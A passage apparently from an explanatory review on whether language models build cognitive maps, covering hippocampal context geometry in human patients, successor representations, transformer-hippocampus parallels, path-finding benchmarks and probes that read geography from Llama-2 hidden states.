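The parallelism score measures the same property without training a probe. It is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows that lead from context 1 to context 2, one for each picture. In the table both arrows are (0, 4), so the angle is zero and the score is 1. In the altered version the arrows are (0, 4) and (4, 0), which are at right angles, so the score is 0. Arrows pointing in opposite directions would give a score of −1.

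The real analysis had eight points, for four pictures in two contexts, and hundreds of neurons. The team trained each probe on three pictures from each context and tested it on the remaining one from each, then averaged the results over all 16 ways of choosing the test points. Courellis calls a representation of context abstract if a probe for context generalises to the held-out pictures. For the parallelism score, the team averaged the cosines and kept the pairing of points that gave the highest value. Even random data can score above zero this way, so they compared every result with scrambled versions of the data.

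### What changed when patients inferred the rule

The hippocampus represented context in an abstract form, by both measures, only in sessions where patients inferred the reversal. Probes trained on one picture at a time could still read the context correctly 63% of the time in sessions without inference, which was not significantly different from the 67% in sessions with it. But in the sessions with inference, the probes also worked for pictures they had not been trained on. Probes could identify which picture was showing about equally well without inference (73%) and with it (76%), but with inference the code for pictures also began to generalise from one context to the other.

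The other regions the team recorded did not change in this way. In the ventral temporal cortex, which processes what people see, 73% of neurons responded differently to different pictures, but the arrangement of their responses was similar whether or not the patient was inferring the rule.

Several changes in firing produced the new arrangement. Hippocampal neurons fired 60% more slowly on average in sessions with inference, or 32% more slowly once the team removed a few sessions with unusually high rates. Most of the points therefore moved closer together, but the two contexts moved further apart. Context also affected neurons that responded to particular pictures more consistently. If such a neuron fired faster in context 2 for one picture, it was now more likely to do so for the others, which aligned the arrows.

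Even in sessions where patients generally inferred the rule, the abstract representation of context was absent on trials they got wrong. It was already missing in the second before the picture appeared, so neither the picture nor the response to it can explain the difference from correct trials.

After the first session, every patient received the same explanation, which told them to notice which pictures went together. Five patients who had not inferred reversals in the first session began to do so, and an abstract representation of context appeared in their hippocampus. Another four patients heard the same explanation but still did not infer the reversals, and no such representation appeared. This helps to rule out practice, or hearing the explanation, as the reason for the change. However, the comparison involves very few people, and their behavior determined which group they were in.

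### How far the evidence goes

No single patient had enough electrodes to reveal this geometry, so the team pooled 494 hippocampal neurons from many sessions and analysed them as if they came from one brain. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out what hippocampal neurons tend to represent, but it hides differences between people. Sessions with and without inference also mostly involved different neurons. In the three patients who inferred the rule before anyone explained it, context passed the parallelism test but not the generalisation test, perhaps because there were so few neurons. The main result held when the team excluded neurons from areas where seizures began, and when they matched sessions for accuracy on ordinary trials.

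Earlier work had found the same type of geometry in monkeys performing a similar task. An abstract in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) reports it in the hippocampus and two frontal areas, and in a simulated neural network. The geometry therefore seems fairly general, but it may not always be confined to the hippocampus, as it was in the human study. Courellis suggests that the monkeys' long training could have spread the geometry to the cortex.

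A newer study, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026), recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients and found that the cells representing content were mostly different from those representing context. This separation alone would produce a parallelogram, because a change of context shifts the activity of a context-only neuron by the same amount for every picture. But it cannot fully explain the earlier result, because when Courellis's team removed all the neurons that individually responded to context, the remaining neurons still represented context in an abstract form.

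None of this proves that the geometry enables the inference. A patient who loses track of the rule will probably make a mistake, and the hippocampus might only reflect a belief formed elsewhere in the brain. *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* has the same limitation, because it reports only that hippocampal activity in both species differed between correct and incorrect inferences.

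The causal evidence concerns the hippocampus as a whole. Animals that learn to choose A over B and B over C can infer that they should choose A over C, and *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* notes that this ability depends on the hippocampus in rodents. But lesions cannot isolate the effect of the geometry, just as they could not isolate the effect of place-cell firing. To test the geometry itself, researchers would have to shift a patient's hippocampal activity from one context to the other without changing the code for the picture, then check whether the patient pressed the opposite button.

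## Theory: why a network trained to predict might learn a map

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token. If the model forms a map, either the map helps with prediction or it results from how the network happens to store what it learns. Theorists have built models in which prediction produces maps much like those in the hippocampus. They have also found simple route-finding tasks that next-token training fails to teach.

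### Predicting further than one step

The successor representation, which the computer scientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is the simplest case of prediction producing something like a map. It is a table of expected visits to each place, with a row for each starting place and later visits counting for less. Menezes and colleagues used this table to simulate latent learning. In 2017 Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed that the hippocampus stores such a table.

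Let *T* be the transition matrix, whose entries are the probabilities of stepping from each place to each other place. Let γ be a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of a visit with every further step. The table is then

*M* = *I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + … = (*I* − γ*T*)⁻¹,

where the identity matrix *I* counts the present visit, γ*T* the next one, and so on.

Suppose A leads to B, B leads to C, and the journey ends at C. With γ = 0.5, the row for A is 1, 0.5, 0.25. To find the value of A, the animal multiplies each entry by the reward at that place and adds the results. If C holds 8 pellets of food and the other places hold none, A is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the food at C doubles, the value of A rises to 4 as soon as the animal learns of the increase, because the table does not have to change.

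Suppose B now leads to an empty place, D, instead of C. The correct row for A is 1 for A, 0.5 for B, 0 for C and 0.25 for D. The stored row still has 0.25 for C, so the animal still values A at 2 even though the trip will end without a reward. Researchers usually assume that animals and simulated agents learn the table from experience. After each step, they move the row for the place they left towards one visit to that place plus γ times the row for the place they reached. An animal that starts at B and walks to D therefore corrects the row for B, but the row for A stays wrong until the animal next walks from A to B. On a longer chain, the correction moves back only one link at a time. An agent that stored *T* could change the entries for B and recalculate everything else.

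The table also depends on the animal's habits, because *T* describes where it usually goes. An animal that always heads straight for food will learn a different table from one that wanders, even in the same building.

### Reusing structure in a new place

A successor representation is tied to particular places, so it is no help in an unfamiliar building. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampal region that James Whittington and others published in 2020, avoids this problem by learning the structure of space separately from the items in it. It learns by predicting what comes next on a walk. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) gives the example of a walker who sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, then heads west. The walker has never gone from the pig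 to the cat, but the four moves cancel out, so the cat must come next.

One part of the model keeps a location code *g*, a list of numbers that it updates after each action *a*:

*g*_new = σ(*g* *W*ₐ).

Here *W*ₐ is a learned matrix for that action and σ is a simple nonlinear function. This is path integration, except that the network has to learn what each action does. Because it trains on many grids containing different items, the matrices can only capture what the grids have in common, such as that going south undoes going north. The other part is a memory that binds each location code to the item at that location. When the walker's location code returns to its starting value, the memory retrieves the cat.

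Whittington and colleagues showed that this retrieval is closely related to attention in a transformer. Let *G* be the list of past location codes, *X* the list of items seen there, and *d* the length of a code. A simplified version of the original model and a transformer retrieve an item as follows:

original model: item = α *g* *G*ᵀ *X*

transformer: item = softmax(*g* *G*ᵀ / √*d*) *X*

In both models, the present location code is the query, past location codes are the keys and items are the values. The original multiplies the similarity scores by a constant α, whereas the transformer uses softmax to turn them into positive weights that add up to one. After training, the transformer's location codes resembled grid cells, as well as band cells, which fire in stripes across the floor.

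An ordinary language model differs from this transformer in important ways. Whittington and colleagues' position codes depend on the walker's actions, so a walker who returns to the cat gets the same code as before. A standard transformer's position codes depend only on a token's place in the sequence. The team also computed queries and keys from position codes alone and values from items alone, whereas a language model computes all three from hidden states that mix position and content. Their algebra covers a single retrieval step with the nonlinearity removed, and they trained their model only on walks with labelled moves.

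The result therefore shows that attention can serve as the memory for a map, but not that it does so in a language model. A language model could still build location codes in its early layers and match them in later ones. Qin and colleagues found that large models bind names to a reusable relational structure, though the models mostly answered questions by combining separate links.

Dileep George and colleagues' clone-structured graph model, published in 2021, deals with places that look the same. A hotel might have two identical corridors, one leading from the lobby to the gym and the other from the bar to the pool. A model with a single state for "corridor" can only guess whether the gym or the pool comes next. The clone-structured model has several hidden copies of each observation and learns which copy follows which. Because it predicts better with a separate copy for each corridor, learning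 to predict is enough to make it separate the two. It learns a relational graph of places, without coordinates, that it can search for routes.

### Why next-token training can fail to teach planning

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed an easy planning task that next-token training fails to teach. The task uses a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length spread out from a start node. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then gives the start and a goal at the tip of one arm. The model has to write the path from start to goal. The path is trivial to find backwards from the goal, because only one link leads into each node. But the model writes forwards, so it has to work out the whole path before it can choose the first node after the start.

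During standard training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. From the second node of the path onwards, the model can find the link that begins with the previous node and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on cues from his handler.

Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn to plan only from its mistakes on the first node. Choosing that node on a five-link path takes five correct lookups in a row. If the model could try ten procedures for each lookup, there would be 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. All but the right one would do equally badly, so training would give no sign of partial progress.

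Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer, the pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models fit up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the correct arm no more often than expected by chance. If the researchers supplied the first node of a wrong arm, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end. Even models trained from scratch learned to write the path backwards, so the architecture was not the obstacle.

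Hiding the correct earlier tokens during training also worked on some of the easier graphs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this fix worked inconsistently but is still evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure. The argument applies to models that must give the path immediately. A reasoning model could avoid the problem by first writing the path from goal to start.

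### Which connections a model learns from example paths

Every path-star prompt contains a new graph. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, studied what a transformer learns about one fixed graph from example paths, each preceded by its start and target. In their simplified one-layer model, the score for moving to node *k*, when the current node is *i* and the target is *j*, is

score(*k*) = *L*(*i*, *k*) + *R*(*j*, *k*).

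The table *L* records which nodes are linked, and *R* records which nodes can lead to which targets. If both tables were complete, choosing a node that scored highly in both would always produce a valid path.

Training fills in *L* for every link in the examples. It fills in *R* only for nodes that come after the start on an example path to that same target. Suppose the examples are P→Q, P→X and Q→S→T, and someone asks for a path from P to T. In table *L*, Q and X are equally good next steps from P. For target T, *R* contains only S and T, because Q appeared only as a starting point. Nothing in the tables favours Q over X, even though the example links lead to T only through Q. The model might even jump straight to S, which can lead to T but has no link from P.

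More training on the same examples does not help. The loss is lowest when the model's probability for each next step matches how often that step occurs in the training data. The data never includes a move to Q on the way to T, so every training update involving target T lowers the entry for Q.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in full transformers with one to six layers, trained on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. In the one-layer models they examined, real connections that were missing from the examples had almost the same weights as connections that did not exist. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy above 90% when *R* contained the start or one of its neighbours, but only about 60% when the model had to look one link further.

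To address this, Zhong and colleagues train the model to predict several tokens ahead. Suppose another training path reaches T through S. When the model fails to predict S two steps ahead, the correction strengthens the entries in *R* for every node the model has learned leads to S, including Q. The model can then learn that Q leads to T without an example of a path between them. But the same correction can also strengthen entries in *L* for links that do not exist. In their experiments, the benefit outweighed this drawback.

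### Memorised links that form a geometry

Nagarajan later helped to find a case in which models do solve the path-star task. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues had models memorise one giant path-star graph in their weights instead of reading a new one in each prompt. The models learned every link in both directions. For 75% of the arms, they also learned which first node leads to the tip, without being shown the rest of the path. They were then given the tips of the remaining arms and had to name the first node. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy was as high as 100%.

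A model that looked up one link at a time should have faced the same hopeless search as before. Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain its success by contrasting two ways to store links. Let Φ(*u*) be the vector for node *u*. The strength of the link between *u* and *v* could be either of these:

associative memory: Φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* Φ(*v*)

geometric memory: Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*)

In associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary labels and the matrix *W* stores which labels go together. In geometric memory, linked nodes have similar vectors. Each node is close to its neighbours, which are close to theirs, so the whole arm clusters together. Suppose the tip of one arm is at (0.9, 0.1), the first node of that arm is at (0.8, 0.2) and the first node of another arm is at (0.2, 0.8). The tip's dot products with the two first nodes are 0.74 and 0.26, so the model can pick the right arm in one comparison, however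 long the arm is.

The trained models' vectors clustered by arm, even when the models had learned only individual links. Models trained that way could learn to choose the first node, including for arms they had not practised on. When the researchers froze the node vectors so that no geometry could form, the models failed. This is good evidence that the geometry helps the model find the path.

It is less clear why the geometry forms. The same networks can store the links associatively, which takes about as much information. On small graphs, associative memory formed in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a simpler, two-layer network. Its vectors follow the graph's smoothest patterns, which assign each node a number so that neighbours' numbers differ as little as possible. On a chain, the smoothest pattern that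 varies at all increases from one end to the other, so each node's number reflects its position in the whole chain.

The successor representation emphasises the same patterns. If every node has the same number of links and the animal moves at random, a pattern that one step multiplies by λ has weight 1/(1 − γλ) in *M*. With γ = 0.9, the weight is about 7 for a smooth pattern with λ = 0.95 and about 0.5 for a jagged one with λ = −0.95. Stachenfeld and colleagues found that in open rooms these patterns look rather like the firing of grid cells. The two representations may also share a weakness, since changing one link can affect the positions of many nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that geometric memory makes individual facts harder to edit.

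Their results do not refute ALPINE, because the training data were different. They suggest that Wang and colleagues' models failed because they were trained only on whole paths and never memorised links separately. They also found that learning links in both directions was critical on large graphs. Their evidence comes from invented graphs, mostly of one shape, and from fairly small models.

*When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty, November 2026) suggests that this geometry does not always emerge. The researchers trained small transformers to name a node's successor in 60-node graphs, and accuracy was above 99.9% on every type of graph. They then checked whether nodes further apart in the graph also had vectors further apart. The rank correlation was only 0.04 for one-way chains and cycles, but 0.63 for small-world graphs, which combine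 local links with a few random shortcuts. Training on eight-node random walks gave a similar pattern.

Reddy and colleagues argue that chains and cycles allow many equivalent solutions because their nodes are interchangeable in the task. This argument is not fully convincing for cycles, since rotating a circle preserves the distances between its points. A simpler explanation may be that nearby nodes in a small-world graph share many successors, so giving them similar vectors helps with prediction, whereas no two nodes in a one-way chain share a successor. The distance measures Reddy and colleagues use could also miss some of the geometries that Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe, in which immediate neighbours are far apart and nodes two links apart are close together.

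### What different training data should produce

A model trained on complete routes to a fixed set of goals should do little more than memorize those routes. ALPINE suggests that the model will also learn the individual links and can add a step to the start of a known route. It should still struggle to join two routes.

A relational graph is more likely to form when the data show each link independently of any goal. Random walks do this, because the next step depends only on the current place. If some places look alike, the model also needs enough of the preceding walk to tell them apart. If the links form a geometry, distances in it should reflect the number of links between places rather than kilometres.

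A metric map requires moves to combine in the same way everywhere. The best training data would be walks with labelled directions through many layouts, with new place names each time so that memorising them is useless. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on random walks of this kind led to a coordinate map, while training on shortest paths did not.

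A network trained on comparisons can learn a one-dimensional metric map. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) analyses networks that learn only neighbouring pairs, such as A > B and B > C. If a network represents the two items separately and adds their contributions, it gives each item a rank and can compare A with C by subtracting one rank from the other. If it represents every pair as a single unit, it learns a lookup table and cannot compare A with C. Typical networks with one hidden layer are much closer to the first case, so they should place the items along a line.

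A model that relies on a geometry in its weights should struggle with transition revaluation, as a model with a successor representation does. For a language model, the test is harder if the map comes from training. Stating in a prompt that a bridge has closed does not change the map stored in the weights, so the model has to combine the new fact with a map that still contains the bridge.

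## Behavioural tests: routes, detours and distances described in text

The most direct way to look for a cognitive map in a language model is to describe connected places in a prompt, ask for a route and check the answer. In 2023 the best models often failed this test on graphs of 15 or 16 places. Newer models find much longer routes, partly because they write out a search before they answer. Writing out the search improves their planning, but it also means that a correct route is weaker evidence of an internal map.

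### CogEval

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) reports the first systematic test. The team turned experiments on human planning into text prompts and gave these to eight language models, including GPT-4. The original experiments used pictures or videos, so the models were unlikely to have seen the questions in training. The team collected 30 answers from each OpenAI model for every prompt at each of three temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, with almost no randomness at 0.

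The prompts described six graphs. Two were small, one with a pair of corridors and the other shaped like a tree. A third had corridors twice as long and moves with uncertain outcomes. The other three consisted of clusters, with many links inside each and few between them. The items in a graph could be rooms, people who knew each other or related objects. A model that used only the structure should have done equally well with all three kinds of item, but scores differed significantly between them.

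One prompt describes a lobby with doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds 10 dollars, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds 50. The model has to choose a room from the lobby, and the right choice is room 2. To test transition revaluation, the researchers then tell the model that in room 3 "the door at its end suddenly leads to room 6", and that room 4 now leads to room 5. This makes room 1 the right choice, although nobody in the story has walked from room 1 to room 6. A model that had only stored the two original routes would still choose room 2.

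Other prompts changed the rewards, added a door that created a shortcut, or blocked the usual route to the money and offered a detour. The table gives GPT-4's average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| Path of one step | 0.99 |
| Path of two steps | 0.82 |
| Path of three steps | 0.55 |
| Path of *n* steps, up to the longest the graph requires | 0.47 |
| Path to the largest reward | 0.58 |
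| Reward revaluation (the rewards change) | 0.67 |
| Transition revaluation (the links change) | 0.60 |
| Shortcut through a new door | 0.56 |
| Detour around a blocked door | 0.55 |

GPT-4 clearly got worse as paths got longer. Its scores after a change are harder to interpret. It scored 0.60 on transition revaluation, but only 0.58 on finding the largest reward when nothing had changed. In the example with two corridors, guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4's main problem may therefore have been finding the best route at all, rather than updating its plan, though the averages may not cover the same mix of graphs.

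The worst results came from the clustered graphs. When GPT-4 had to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it failed in all 30 runs at temperature 0, and at higher temperatures it succeeded at most 10% of the time. It invented links, went in loops and sometimes proposed several steps to reach a directly linked place. The size of the graph does not fully explain these failures, because the models often did worse with 15 places in three clusters than with 16 places in four clusters that had better connections between them.

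Momennejad and colleagues concluded that planning had not emerged in these models, possibly because the models did not understand the relations between places. They noted that the prompts for small graphs describe whole routes, so a model can retrieve one and change a single step. The prompts for clustered graphs give only individual links, which the model must join. On this view, the models had something like route memory.

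However, the models could list the links correctly when asked, so they had access to the relational graph, at least as text in the prompt. They failed when they had to follow it. With a chain-of-thought prompt, which encourages a model to reason in steps, GPT-4's score on the shortcut task rose from 0.56 to 1.00, but its score on a version with teleportation stayed at about 0.5. A prompt describing breadth-first search, a method that checks every place one step away, then two steps away, and so on, helped GPT-4 find paths inside a cluster but made little difference to paths between clusters.

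### GPT-4 with a checker

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could plan better if several copies of it shared the work. One copy proposed a move and another checked whether the move was allowed. On some tasks, further copies predicted where each move would lead and estimated the remaining distance to the goal.

The team tested the combined system on the CogEval graph where language models had performed worst. The system found the path to the largest reward every time and solved every two-step and three-step problem and nearly every four-step one. It never used a link that did not exist. It also beat the other methods on detours, but when the rewards changed it did no better than GPT-4 with a few worked examples.

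The system did not look ahead on the problems with a fixed number of steps, so much of the improvement probably came from checking each move. GPT-4 could recognise a false link but did not reliably use that ability while writing a route. This weakens the argument that GPT-4 failed because it did not know how the places were connected. It is not evidence of a map inside GPT-4 either, because the checker could work by comparing each move with the list in the prompt.

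### Reasoning models and longer paths

Reasoning models can do this sort of checking themselves, in the steps they write before answering. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first tested them on the hardest graphs in an older benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a valid path 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 79% for DeepSeek-V3, neither of which is a reasoning model. But these graphs have so many links that the start and the goal are on average less than two steps apart.

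Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore built harder problems and graded them by lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to establish which first step is correct. The lookahead is large if two long branches leave the start and the goal is far along one of them. If there is only one way to go from the start, the lookahead is 1 however far away the goal is.

The reasoning models stayed accurate at much longer lookaheads than the ordinary ones and invented far fewer links, but their accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, or earlier when many branches led from the start. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, the full version of o3 found 10% of the paths when there were two branches and none when there were more.

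R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their output limits, and they tended to write less as the lookahead increased. The researchers read R1's reasoning on problems with lookaheads of at least 300. In 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported that there was no path, it missed a link along the way in 15 and one of the links out of the start in 5. In another 20 cases, where it gave a wrong path, 16 contained an invented link. After such a mistake, R1 often reasoned correctly from there and never found the error.

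The order of the links also mattered. Even on simple chains, which have no branches, accuracy fell as the chain got longer. But when the prompt listed the links in the order of travel, every model was nearly perfect. Wording seemed to matter too. The researchers rewrote the same graphs as rules with made-up words, such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi", and asked only for the next step. R1 and o3 then began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64.

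The order and wording of the links should not matter to a model that has already built a relational graph from them, so these results suggest that the models were working through the text instead. The evidence is not conclusive, because a long, shuffled list could also make the graph harder to build, and the rules made the prompts longer.

In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) tested eight newer models on real citations between scientific papers. The papers came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the citations. Each prompt mixed the papers' reference lists with unrelated material, up to 200,000 tokens in total. The models had to judge whether a chain of citations connected two papers, pick out a connected paper from a list, or count all the papers connected to a given one.

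Across the three kinds of question, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 83% to 87% correctly when the path contained up to 16 papers, and 59% when it contained 32. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 75% with 8 papers to 54% with 32. Counting was especially hard, because a model has to explore everything connected to the starting paper. Four of the eight models never got a count right, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 79% to 25% as the group of connected papers grew from 100 to 250.

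Some models appear to have stopped searching too soon. On yes-or-no questions with 16 or more papers in the path, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" almost every time. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.6 Luna and a small Qwen3.5 model picked the connected paper 68% and 72% of the time. When Tran and Saparov added the option "none of these", which was never correct, the two models' accuracy dropped to 14% and 15%, and they wrote about half as much before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash was unaffected and scored 97%.

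The tests of path length used a low reasoning setting, so they may understate what the models can do. But when Tran and Saparov compared reasoning settings on three models, only Luna clearly improved, from 38% to 48%. Because the prompts are long, a model also has to find the relevant links before following them, so these scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's on CogEval.

The graph size at which models fail varies between benchmarks. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 averaged above 0.7 on questions about connections and shortest paths in graphs of 10 nodes, but below 0.2 with 40 nodes. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026), the same model still scored 0.50 on exploration problems with 121 to 160 nodes. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large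 Language Models* (2026) reports a drop in score from 86.9 to 50.5 across four graph sizes. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so a score on one is a poor guide to performance on another.

Language models have largely overcome the difficulty with short paths that CogEval found. They also invent links less often than they did in CogEval, but they still do so in large graphs, where reasoning models also overlook links that are in the prompt. There is less evidence on the failures with changed links and detours, because the studies by Rameshkumar and colleagues and by Tran and Saparov kept each graph fixed while a model worked on it.

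### Directions in a described room

A relational graph is enough to solve all of these route problems, but questions about viewpoint also require keeping track of which way someone is facing. For example, if a lamp is to someone's left and they turn around, the lamp is now on their right.

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, put such questions to 13 models, using descriptions of 100 computer-generated homes in English, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Arabic, Thai and German. The easiest questions covered basic facts about single objects. Harder ones covered how a scene would look from another viewpoint or what had changed after a series of actions. For the last set, the model had to write out the scene as a graph.

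The models did much worse when the viewpoint changed. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 89% of the basic questions correctly but about a quarter of the viewpoint questions. In nearly every language, models that answered at least 40% of the basic questions correctly scored less than half as well on the viewpoint questions.

Most models did better when they had to write a graph. GPT-4o scored 93% on this task in English, compared with 32% on the viewpoint task. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which gave partial credit for graphs but not for viewpoint answers. The graphs also recorded only which object was in which container, so the task didn't require working out directions. The results are consistent with models being able to extract a relational graph from text but struggling with directions.

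Some models could also revise the graph after an imagined change to the scene. Qwen3.5-Flash met the strict standard for a correct graph 100% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 98% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only 39%. This task is similar to CogEval's tests with changed links, but rewriting a relation is easier than planning a new route around a changed link.

Pan and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length, so current reasoning models may do better on viewpoint. Prompting DeepSeek-V4-Flash to think step by step raised its viewpoint score from 10% to 43%, but the same prompting lowered the score of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by 16 percentage points.

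Some of the scores are weak evidence about spatial ability. One viewpoint task had yes-or-no answers, and SmolLM2-1.7B, the smallest model, scored 100% on it in Arabic and Thai but between 0% and 2% in the other six languages. The model most likely gave the same answer every time within each language. When Pan and colleagues left this task out, the drop on viewpoint questions remained in almost all cases.

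It is also unclear how far results from a described room apply to finding a route through a town. SPACE, a 2024 benchmark by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, treats large-scale mapping, which animals need to travel through their surroundings, as a separate ability from small-scale reasoning about the shapes and layouts of objects.

### People given the same text

Pan and colleagues also tested at least three native speakers of each language on a sample of the questions. Participants saw the same text as the models and had no time limit, but could not take notes or draw a diagram. They scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. They averaged 41% on questions about changes to a scene, with little difference between languages.

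People know what happens to left and right when they turn around, so Pan and colleagues think they struggle with these questions because the text-only format makes them hold too many relations in working memory. If so, a model that fails the same questions might also be able to reason about space but have nowhere to keep its intermediate results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved when it wrote out its steps, which fits this explanation.

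However, the pilot supports it only weakly. The researchers deliberately chose harder questions and counted every skipped question as wrong. A score of exactly zero is also suspicious, because the sample included the yes-or-no task, on which people should sometimes have guessed correctly. People and models could also fail the same questions for different reasons. Pan and colleagues plan a better test, in which they will let people take notes and see whether their scores rise.

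### What behaviour cannot settle

A reasoning model that gives the right route may have found it by writing out a search. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how much models can do without writing out the steps. They used the path-star graphs on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had failed, and asked only for the first node on the arm that leads to the goal.

With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 did better than chance on graphs with arms of up to seven steps when the prompt included a few worked examples, and up to five steps when it didn't. These figures are generous, because an arm length counted if the model beat chance with at least one of the five numbers of arms tested. Arm length mattered more than graph size. Models that could handle large graphs with short arms could still fail on a graph with only 13 nodes and two arms of six steps.

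When the researchers instead trained models to write out the path backwards from the goal, the models solved problems with arms of 20 steps after only 20 training updates. So if a reasoning model finds a path of 50 steps, it probably succeeds mostly because it writes out its search. The only map it uses may be the list of links in the prompt.

The limit on unwritten steps is also a clue to how the models work internally. They got worse as the arms got longer, as expected if a model follows links one at a time. A model with the geometric memory that Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe should do as well on long arms as on short ones. But it too would get worse on long arms if its geometry were blurred, so that distant nodes on the same arm drifted apart.

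A model can also answer correctly using facts memorised in training. Using new or invented places removes most of this problem, but other cues can remain. Tran and Saparov point out that a model might guess that two papers are connected because their subjects are similar, even if it has never seen the citations. Guessing the total number of connected papers is much harder.

Wrong answers are just as ambiguous, because a model may lack a map, or it may have missed one link in a long list, stopped early or produced an answer that the scoring program could not read. For example, when Pan and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to reason before writing a graph, the share of its graphs in a usable format fell from 70% to 7%. This drop does not show whether the model knew where the objects were.

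Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by switching off written reasoning, shuffling the links or changing the names. They can also withhold the list of links, so that the model has to infer a grid from a random walk or explore an environment. But a model that gave Park, Mill and Quay coordinates as it read the prompt could still give the same answers as one that added up the roads only when asked. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the model's hidden states before it reads the question.

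## Decoding studies: geography and time read from hidden states

If a language model stored a map of the world during training, its hidden state at a place name might contain the place's location before anyone asks about it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested this on the open-weight Llama-2 models and could read latitude and longitude from the hidden states quite accurately. Researchers still disagree about what this accuracy means, because simple counts of which words occur together also contain a rough map.

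### A world map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names, including Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, through the models and saved the hidden state at the last token of each name. They also used sets of places in the United States and New York City, and three sets of dates: when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when newspaper headlines appeared.

A hidden state in Llama-2 has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe could easily memorise quirks of the places used to fit it. Ridge regression limits this by penalising large weights. If *A* holds the hidden states and *Y* the true coordinates, it chooses the weights *W* that minimise

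‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then scored the probes on places left out of the fitting. Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every place the average coordinates. It is negative for anything worse.

For places around the world, the R² of linear probes rose from 0.88 in the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.91 in the largest. It was 0.80 to 0.86 within the United States but only 0.22 to 0.36 within New York City, where many of the places are obscure. For years of death, it was 0.79 to 0.84. Nonlinear probes did little better. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made almost no difference, so the model seems to retrieve this information from the name alone.

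In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) repeated the world test on many other models. Even tiny models yielded a recognisable map, and the fit improved steadily with size. But the errors became more uneven across countries as models grew, and they tended to be smaller in countries whose names were common in the training text.

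Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activity tracked location or date. Fixing a date neuron at different values changed the smallest Llama-2 model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out. Setting a location neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" in a passage about Mount Etna. Zeroing another location neuron most affected predictions of climate codes in descriptions of towns. These experiments show that the model uses some of this information, but a model can associate Etna with Europe without representing its coordinates.

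Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They add that a representation of space and time is not in itself a causal world model, and that they only conjecture that it underlies one. Their probes meet the basic definition that Li and colleagues later proposed, but Gurnee and Tegmark did not check whether equally simple probes could recover the coordinates from something cruder than a language model.

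### A map made of country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised another worry. Suppose a hidden state contains no coordinates, only a number for each country that is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. A probe could then learn the following weights, in degrees north and east:

latitude = 46 × France + 62 × Norway + 0 × Kenya

longitude = 2 × France + 10 × Norway + 38 × Kenya

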